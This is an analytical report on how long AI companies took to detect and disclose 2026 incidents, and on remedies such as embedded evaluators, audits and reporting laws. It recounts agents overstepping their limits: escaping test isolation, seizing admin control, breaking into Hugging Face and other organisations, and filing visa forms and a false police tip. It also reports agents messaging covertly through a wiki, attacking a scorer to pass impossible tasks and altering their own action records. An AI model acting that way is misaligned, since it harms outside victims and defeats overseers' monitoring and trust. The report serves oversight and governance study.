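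Detection took the longest, at eight days from the first access to Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI took another day to make the connection to Hugging Face and one more to announce it. It made the connection partly through luck, because the alert came from what agents did inside OpenAI's systems after the attack had ended. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look.

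#### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. On 26 May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to one of the cybersecurity tests, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

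Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It also says its incident-response leaders did not understand at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

None of the incidents had caused the kind of harm that most rules require before a report is due. The table shows when an outsider would have learned of them under a 72-hour reporting rule that covered near misses.

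| What OpenAI's staff saw | Date | Report due | Days left before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with forbidden internet access | 26 May | 29 May | 43 |
| Suspicious activity traced to a cybersecurity test | 27 June | 30 June | 11 |
| Agents in control of an internal service | 5 July | 8 July | 3 |

OpenAI's report gives the dates on which staff saw these things, but whether telling officials would have prevented the attack is conjecture. The 27 June alert probably offered the best chance, because staff already knew which test the activity came from, and an official with 11 days could at least have asked why that test was still running. A report made on 8 July would have arrived after the tests resumed, when OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

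Warning Hugging Face might have helped more than warning a regulator. On 26 May, agents in a separate training run used other people's Hugging Face accounts to create content on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But if it had told Hugging Face in May, the site's security team could have had about six weeks before the attack to look for accounts that agents might misuse.

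Identifying the model sooner would also have helped OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was behind them. If Hugging Face had been able to call OpenAI on 13 July, OpenAI could have stopped the test six days before agents broke further into its own systems on 19 July.

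#### What the independent investigation added

The fullest accounts, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI admitted its role. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

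Researchers studied more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and thoughts. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. The agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. By then, the press had widely repeated OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents were hunting for test answers.

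METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI chose the period that the researchers could investigate and was allowed to remove non-public information from their report. METR said the report noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. The three researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

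METR's investigation did not cover the incidents in May or how OpenAI detected and handled the attack. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own account of when its staff noticed each warning and how they interpreted it. They can learn much more from METR about why the agents attacked than about whether OpenAI could have acted sooner.

By 5 August, METR had given OpenAI a first private report. On later visits, the researchers obtained more complete records, which they believe greatly improved their findings. But officials and other developers might have preferred a rough account three weeks earlier. According to The Decoder, METR suggested that narrower initial investigations could provide the basic facts sooner, followed by a deeper study.

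The research model was still in use when the public first heard of OpenAI's role. OpenAI did not stop all training and use of it until 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another saved version from the same family. After the announcement, outsiders therefore had four days to press for a complete halt before OpenAI ordered one.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. The public had learned of it by 23 September, after 97 days.

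OpenAI has not given an exact day in August, but a month before 10 September would be around 10 August. On that estimate, detection took about 53 days and notification another 31. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

Under a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have learned of the event around 13 August, 56 days after it happened. That would have cut four weeks from the wait but left most of it. Australia would have learned much sooner only if OpenAI or the portal's operators had noticed the access in June.

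The government might have used the extra four weeks to check the portal and similar systems for further access, and it would have been more likely to find intact logs. No account of the incident shows that the delay caused additional damage. But the timing mattered for decisions about OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on 3 September, a week before it wrote to the Australian government. Officials and customers deciding how far to trust OpenAI's safeguards did not know what the company already knew, that one of its agents had entered a government system in June.

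### Anthropic's delays

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches dating back to April, so the public learned of the earliest one 91 to 120 days after it happened. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that a configuration error had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, which led to the breaches.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* suggests that the Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to review more than 140,000 test runs, and that this review turned up the three cases. If the review began only after OpenAI announced the intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic searched its records and told the public within nine days. In that case, almost all of the delay was in detection, and the first breach would have gone undetected for at least 82 days.

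Anthropic already had the records it needed to find the problem but had evidently not searched them for this kind of behaviour. If it had found the first breach in April and warned other developers, OpenAI might have tested its own isolation more thoroughly before July. This is speculative because the two companies had different weaknesses, but a warning that a competitor's test agents were reaching real organisations would still have been a good reason to check.

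Two later disclosures came from a wider review of unintended actions. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) reports that a model practising on a copy of a US government form went to the real State Department website when the copy failed to load. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself told the government about the incident and disclosed it publicly in October, at least 123 days after the first applications.

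It is not known when Anthropic noticed the applications, so the delay in detecting them cannot be separated from the delay in reporting them. If someone had spotted the first applications in May, Anthropic could have blocked the model from the real website, which would probably have prevented the August ones.

In the other case, detection took longer than reporting. In July a model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months. An earlier warning could have stopped investigators from following a false lead, though nothing in Hoefer's account indicates that the tip led to an arrest.

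### Google and Meta

In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory. Google confirmed the incident around 19 September, 111 to 141 days later. Fischer and Presta say the company waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. May was much earlier than that, so they are presumably counting from when Google learned of the incident, which would have been in late July.

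On this reading, detection and disclosure each took about two months. But that split is less certain than in the Medicare case, because the laboratory may have noticed the break-ins before Google did. When two organisations are involved, each can also more easily assume that the other will report. It is not known when the three victims learned of the break-ins. If they first heard in September, they lost up to four months in which they could have checked what the agents had changed.

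On 9 October the European Commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that agents had escaped the control of Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. She also mentioned independent organisations that test models. The article gives no date for Meta's incident, so it can't be used to work out how long outsiders waited to learn of it or which delay was longest.

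### The German wiki

For two months in spring 2026, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki to exchange messages, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or a regulator, discovered the incident, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters finding that the company's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything.

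OpenAI had reported the incident to the European Commission, but a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the AI Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". It is also unclear which type of serious incident the report covered, since nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm.

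OpenAI has argued that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour in training, testing or use, PYMNTS reports. That is fair for incidents that cause no obvious harm, and the company promised to publish a disclosure framework. But OpenAI did not need a standard to tell the wiki's owner that its agents were posting there. If it had noticed and investigated the posts early, it might also have learned sooner that its agents would look for ways to communicate when it tried to separate them.

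### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute had an incident in its own test runs between 25 and 28 July and reported it about a week later, roughly ten days after it began. That was much faster than in the Medicare, Anthropic or Google cases.

UK AISI ran the tests itself, so it did not have to wait for a company to share the logs. It also had no product to sell. However, the Hugging Face attack had become public only days before, so anyone running similar tests in late July had a strong reason to check what their agents were doing. One case cannot show how much of the speed came from UK AISI's independence and how much from timing. It does show that an organisation can report an incident within days, before completing a full investigation.

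### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

GovAI reports that the California officials concluded the intrusion fell below the state's reporting threshold, but it doesn't give their reasons. The most likely reason is that nobody reported any death or injury, which most of SB 53's categories require.

The category for a model that deceives its developer comes closer to applying. METR found that agents had studied how to alter the records of their own actions, and had succeeded in small ways in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the law's exception for tests that deliberately provoke deception might not apply. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. A prosecutor would also have to show that their deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which would be difficult.

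This evidence became public too late to affect an ordinary report. If the law's 15-day reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents, a report would have been due by 4 August, 22 days before METR published. A company can easily decide that an event falls below the threshold before anyone has examined the records that might change that decision.

Public accounts do not include the date on which OpenAI notified the European authorities. OpenAI has signed the EU Code of Practice. If the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code and the five-day reporting period began on 20 July, the report was due by 25 July. The Commission could not yet enforce the rules, and The Next Web reports that the unit preparing to do so had 36 people.

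Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that the intrusion was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Other lawyers doubt that the intrusion was reportable. They disagree partly over what counts as a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that the attack arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

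The other disagreement is over whether the Act covers a model during testing. Its exemption for research and testing might apply, because the model behind most of the attack was never meant to go on sale. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said the rules do not apply during the test itself but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists think the Act does not cover these incidents. A court may eventually have to decide which reading is right.

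The Commission has better arguments in the Hugging Face case than it would in many others, because agents damaged the security of another company's working systems and one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, also had a commercial version. If an agent based only on an unreleased model escaped in the same way but took over an abandoned website and harmed nobody, the Commission would have neither a clear victim nor a model on the market to point to.

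The Commission may be able to avoid part of this dispute. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek article based on Bloomberg's reporting, cites unnamed sources who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The sources expect formal investigations to start in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information, though some outlets have already described its inquiries as investigations.

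Voluntary US guidance issued in October by NIST, the NSA and CISA uses a wider definition. It defines a "super intelligence control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. Hoefer explains that the guidance also defines near misses and provides channels for reporting both incidents and near misses. The Hugging Face attack would clearly count as an incident, and the warnings of 27 June and 5 July very probably would too.

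### Where the time went

The table compares the cases where at least one delay can be calculated or reasonably estimated. Delays are given as ranges where only the month of an event is known.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notifying those affected | Event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 10 days for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare portal | About 53 days | About 31 days | Up to 97 days |
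| Anthropic's first breach | Probably at least 82 days | Unknown | 91–120 days |
| False police tip | About two months | One or two weeks | 70–100 days |
| Gemini | Probably about two months | Unknown | 111–141 days |
| First visa applications | Unknown | Unknown | At least 123 days |
| UK AISI's test runs | Unknown | Unknown | About 7–10 days |

Where the dates are precise enough to separate the stages, detection usually took longest. A shorter legal deadline would have made little difference to the police tip, because Anthropic informed the police fairly soon after finding it. A shorter deadline would have helped more in Australia, and it could have removed most of a two-month wait at Google if the company did learn of the break-ins in late July.

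Officials can also spend a long time gathering information after the first report. On 6 November, 116 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents they had had and which occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

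These cases include only incidents that somebody noticed and that a company, victim, researcher or journalist made public. If the allegations in California's lawsuit are correct, OpenAI has not disclosed most of its losses of control. The missing cases may be less serious, but nobody outside the companies can check that.

The selection could distort the delays in either direction. Journalists are more likely to write about a company that stayed silent for months, which would make the typical wait look longer than it was. Incidents that nobody has detected are missing, which would make the wait look shorter. Recent months are especially incomplete. If the public waited as long to learn of an incident on 1 October as it did to learn of the Medicare case, it would not hear about the incident until 6 January 2027.

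## How undisclosed company decisions remove the chance to intervene

Outsiders don't see most decisions made inside an AI company. If managers start using a new model, accept a worrying test result or relax a safety rule, outsiders usually find out only when the company or one of its employees tells them, which may be weeks after the decision took effect. By contrast, the victim of a break-in may notice it, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

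A company may leave four things undisclosed: that a model exists, what its tests showed, why managers decided to proceed, and how the company has changed its safety rules. In each case, outsiders lose a different opportunity to intervene.

### Models that outsiders have not heard of

On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the review mentioned three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The public therefore heard of Model 2 between 97 and 127 days after its training ended.

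Anthropic's staff were already using unreleased models in their research. Those with access to the most capable one said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But METR also found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

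Outsiders lost the chance to examine a model before it helped build the next one. If a regulator had heard of Model 2 at the end of July, it could have asked who was using the model and whether anyone had tested it for sabotage. By November, Anthropic had trained two more models, and any contribution from Model 2 was already part of them.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data from mid-August to late October, so METR's researchers probably knew of some of the company's models weeks before the public did. Their job was to measure the pace of research, and they had no power to delay it. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the gap between what companies have internally and what anyone has meaningfully overseen should not become arbitrarily large. Regulators know too little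 about internal systems to measure that gap.

### Test results that outsiders cannot see or check

Outsiders who know about a model may still not know how it performed in tests. METR examined GPT-4 and an early version of Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and that there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect the release. METR could therefore have reported an alarming result only to the company about to launch the model.

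Companies now let evaluators publish much more, but they still remove material. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November review. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. METR could still publish its main conclusion, that the rate of improvement had roughly doubled, but the redactions limited how it could present more detailed estimates. METR's own staff disagreed about some of these estimates, so outside statisticians might have added something useful.

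With earlier access to results, a hospital could postpone adopting a model until the company had fixed a flaw. A redacted report is less useful for that decision, because readers may know the conclusion but not whether the evidence supports it. SB 53 handles redactions fairly well in the documents it covers. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers then know that something is missing, and investigators may be able to obtain the full version later. These rules do not apply to a report that an evaluator publishes by agreement with a company.

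### Transparency reports that came late or not at all

In 2025, companies could also publish their test results late, or never, without breaking any American law on frontier AI. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Tom's Guide's May article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* noted that some reports took months to appear and that xAI had missed its own deadline for a safety document.

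When a company publishes its test report three weeks after releasing a model, customers have already built products on the model. If the company never publishes the report, outsiders can't tell whether it found a problem, fixed the problem or skipped the test.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required a report by the day of release, so a late report violates state law. OpenAI met that deadline with GPT-6 Astra. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how often developers meet the deadline. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI did not rely on SB 53.

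The deadline does not cover outside reviews of what a company has written, and these can take much longer. METR reviewed sections of two risk reports that Anthropic published in 2026.

| Anthropic's report | Section METR reviewed | METR's review published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | 8 May | 69–96 days |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | 20 October | 50–80 days |
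| August 2026 | Automated research and development | 5 November | 66–96 days |

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, after publishing the August report but before either review of it came out. METR published a summary of its own pre-release tests of Opus 5.5 on launch day. Customers therefore had an outside assessment of the new model, but only Anthropic's account of the wider risks. METR may have given Anthropic its comments privately before publishing, in which case the company could have acted on them sooner than anyone else.

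### Reasons for going ahead

Test results rarely settle a decision on their own, because a manager still has to decide whether a failure matters, whether a repair is good enough and whether the testers have had enough time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's employees were worried about the speed of releases and did not have enough time to test models properly. A published score would not show how short the testing period was. If officials had known, they could have asked for another week before the launch.

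A better-documented case came just before the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The public learned of the decision to resume on 26 August, 50 days after OpenAI made it. An outsider who had seen the reasoning on 7 July could have asked whether anyone had attacked the repaired system before the tests restarted, a simple question that people under pressure can easily forget.

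For each such decision, a company could record on a single page who approved the step, what evidence they relied on, what would have made them stop, and who disagreed. A regulator could read the page the same day. Managers might write it with the regulator in mind and leave out their real doubts, so the page would be most useful if investigators could later compare it with internal messages.

### Changes to a company's own safety rules

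Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally included a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards did not keep up with its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with published roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

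The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful one, and with it some influence over how the industry develops. But a pledge to pause is most useful in a close race, when the temptation to continue is strongest. The new condition also depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, which outsiders cannot judge if its competitors' best models are secret too.

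Anthropic published the new policy once it was finished, when outsiders could no longer affect what went into it. With a month's notice, researchers could have asked how Anthropic would measure its lead, and employees and investors could have objected. Legislators who were counting on voluntary pauses could have started drafting a substitute.

SB 53 gives outsiders no such notice. A large developer has 30 days after making a material change to its framework to publish the change and its reasons. If a company relaxes a rule on day 0, starts a risky training run that the old rule would have blocked on day 5, and publishes the change on day 30, outsiders learn of the change 25 days after the run began. SB 53 would punish the company for breaking its framework, but the company hasn't broken it, because it changed the framework first. Requiring companies to publish any weakening of a framework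 30 days before it takes effect would close this gap and still let them tighten their rules immediately.

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026, even though Transformer titled its article on the revision *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Losing the pledge mattered less than that title suggests, but it left outsiders without a published promise to cite when they thought Anthropic ought to stop.

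### Why companies keep decisions confidential

Some secrecy protects the public, because attackers could exploit a published flaw before anyone fixed it. McCandlish gave a similar reason for redacting METR's review. He thought publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

He also called the information commercially sensitive. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI and Anthropic feared that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. A person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that evaluators can need the information companies want to protect in order to judge a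 model's risk. For example, a new training method may be both a company's main advantage and the reason its model learned to deceive.

Giving more people access also gives thieves more targets. METR, a small non-profit that holds details of several companies' unreleased models, is an obvious one. It disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

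An engineer may also describe a risk less frankly if a journalist or an opposing lawyer could read the memo. But secrecy can make employees less candid too, if they fear punishment for telling an outside evaluator what they know.

Confidential disclosure to a regulator addresses the commercial objection well, because competitors never see the documents. It also lets someone outside the company ask questions without putting attack methods into circulation. An AI law could also protect candour by copying a US rule that lets a bank give its supervisor legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. Under that rule, the bank's lawyers have less reason to keep written warnings from the supervisor.

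The security objection is harder to meet, because a government database of unreleased models' weaknesses would attract spies. Officials can reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest similar arrangements for auditors, such as tiered access, time limits and "clean rooms" where people can inspect material but not remove it. Evaluators need protection too. In a pilot described in MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, which stops a developer from preparing its model for them.

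Confidential disclosure to a regulator still leaves everyone else uninformed. Independent scientists cannot find mistakes in evidence they never see, and the public cannot tell whether officials responded to a warning. A reasonable compromise is for the company to give the regulator the full account immediately and publish most of it after repairing the flaw.

### How soon each remedy reveals a decision

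Several remedies already exist or will start soon. They differ greatly in how early they could let an outsider see a decision.

| Remedy | Status in early December 2026 | When an outsider could learn of a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | In force in California for some employees | Before it takes effect, if somebody speaks up |
| Ban on false statements | In force in California | After the company has made a statement and someone disproves it |
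| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary, mostly short pilots | During training, within the agreed scope |
| State-certified verifiers (SB 813) | Law enacted; certification due by 1 January 2028 | Before release, if the company has its model tested |
| Register of AI auditors (AB 1405) | Law enacted | The register itself reveals no decisions |
| Illinois audits | Law enacted; audits from 1 January 2028 | Possibly more than a year later |
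| White House accord | Voluntary | Whenever the company and its auditor agree |

#### Whistleblowers and false statements

An employee may know about a decision before it is final, so a whistleblower can give outsiders the earliest warning. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

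These protections do not cover disclosures to outside evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other employees hesitate to talk to evaluators.

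SB 53's whistleblower protections also leave out contractors, and an embedded evaluator is not the company's employee. California's November proposal to protect contractors and former employees could therefore matter a great deal. Even with that protection, a whistleblower has to recognise the danger, and the official who receives the complaint has to understand it quickly.

SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies much later. The law also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban may stop a company from claiming it ran a test that it skipped. But a company that says nothing about an unreleased model has made no statement to disprove. If it does make a statement, the attorney general has to find evidence that the statement was false, and the company holds most of that evidence. The ban is most useful alongside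 rules that require a company to answer specific questions.

#### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, Anthropic named its first partner, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. They would watch models during training, follow decisions about them, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Evaluators with that access could learn about all four kinds of undisclosed decision as they were made. But Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for access or reporting, and in October it was still working out what Faculty could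 see.

OpenAI announced more specific arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms thezvi quoted and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
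| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother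 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. The pilots do give outside assessors new access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring records while a model is still in training or internal use. No American law requires companies to give this access.

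Outsiders will learn less about why managers proceed. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a manager overruled a failed test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may reveal the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency". This right is valuable because readers can at least tell where the evidence stops. Thezvi's main objection is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A second Transluce project, planned for early 2027, would come closer to doing so because OpenAI intends to explain how test results affect its release decisions.

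Apollo's four months (about 120 days) are also slightly longer than the usual gap between major model releases, which Gomez and colleagues put at roughly 110 days. If Apollo publishes only at the end, OpenAI may already have released another model. A clause letting assessors alert a regulator immediately about a serious danger would help more than a longer final report.

#### State-certified verifiers and annual audits

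SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. These organisations could test frontier models early enough to influence the decision to release them. Requiring such tests is still only one of the November proposals. AB 1405's register may help a company or an agency find an auditor, but somebody still has to commission the audit and grant access.

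From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year and publish a summary. Suppose an audit covers 2028 and the summary appears on 1 March 2029. If a company wrongly skipped a safety test on 10 January 2028, the public would learn of it 416 days later. At one major release every 110 days, the company would have launched three more models by then.

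An annual audit is still useful for things that change slowly. Gomez and colleagues compare three levels of audit. Judgements about a model go out of date fastest, because new jailbreaks and versions appear constantly. Controls such as access and logging change more slowly, and the rules on who may approve or stop a release change least. An auditor could therefore check once a year that the head of safety really can veto a training run, but would need to test the model far more often.

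More frequent audits cost more and interrupt the people who build and protect the models. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits, which mostly happen after deployment, from "assurance", which examines both the process and the results throughout a system's life. A law could combine the two by requiring a full audit every year and a short outside review before each major training run or release. The review would cover only what had changed since the audit.

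A company's internal auditors can examine an undisclosed decision sooner than outsiders can, because they already work there and report to the board. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company's risk management is adequate. Outsiders benefit only if the board acts on the auditors' findings or a regulator asks for their reports.

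#### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord does not explain how the reviews should work, so a company could comply by hiring an auditor who never sees an unreleased model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its November agreements towards its commitments under the accord, so the accord may have hastened them.

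An earlier set of promises suggests what to expect from the 2026 accord. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety and transparency. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found better adversarial testing and more watermarking, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford said it was unclear whether the companies would have made the improvements anyway. The 2026 accord at least has early deadlines, and companies are due to have auditors by 31 December. Outsiders will soon be able to see whom each company has hired, even if they can't see what the auditors are allowed to examine.

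### Who pays and chooses the auditors

AI companies currently choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture might do excellent work, but a harsh report could harm a partnership worth much more to it than the evaluation.

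Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but an evaluator still has reason to please a client that might one day buy it.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it analysed the Hugging Face records with a model that OpenAI supplied free. The model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, so it might have shared the blind spots of the agents it was studying. METR could probably have afforded to pay, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But a company can refuse to give an evaluator access to an unreleased model or internal records, even if the evaluator offers to pay.

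That dependence explains the "soft pressure" that Rif Saurous of METR described to California senators. Some evidence suggests that this pressure affects what evaluators write. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They stood by its findings. METR has also published conclusions uncomfortable for its hosts, including the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's rapid acceleration. So the pressure has not stopped evaluators from criticising companies, but readers cannot tell how much it has softened the criticism.

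Company control over publication adds to the pressure on evaluators. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, after both had publicly promised evaluators independence. OpenAI said it did not seek approval of full reports and only redacted confidential information. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with now controlled what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. New evaluators therefore have a reason to please Anthropic until they can publish without its approval.

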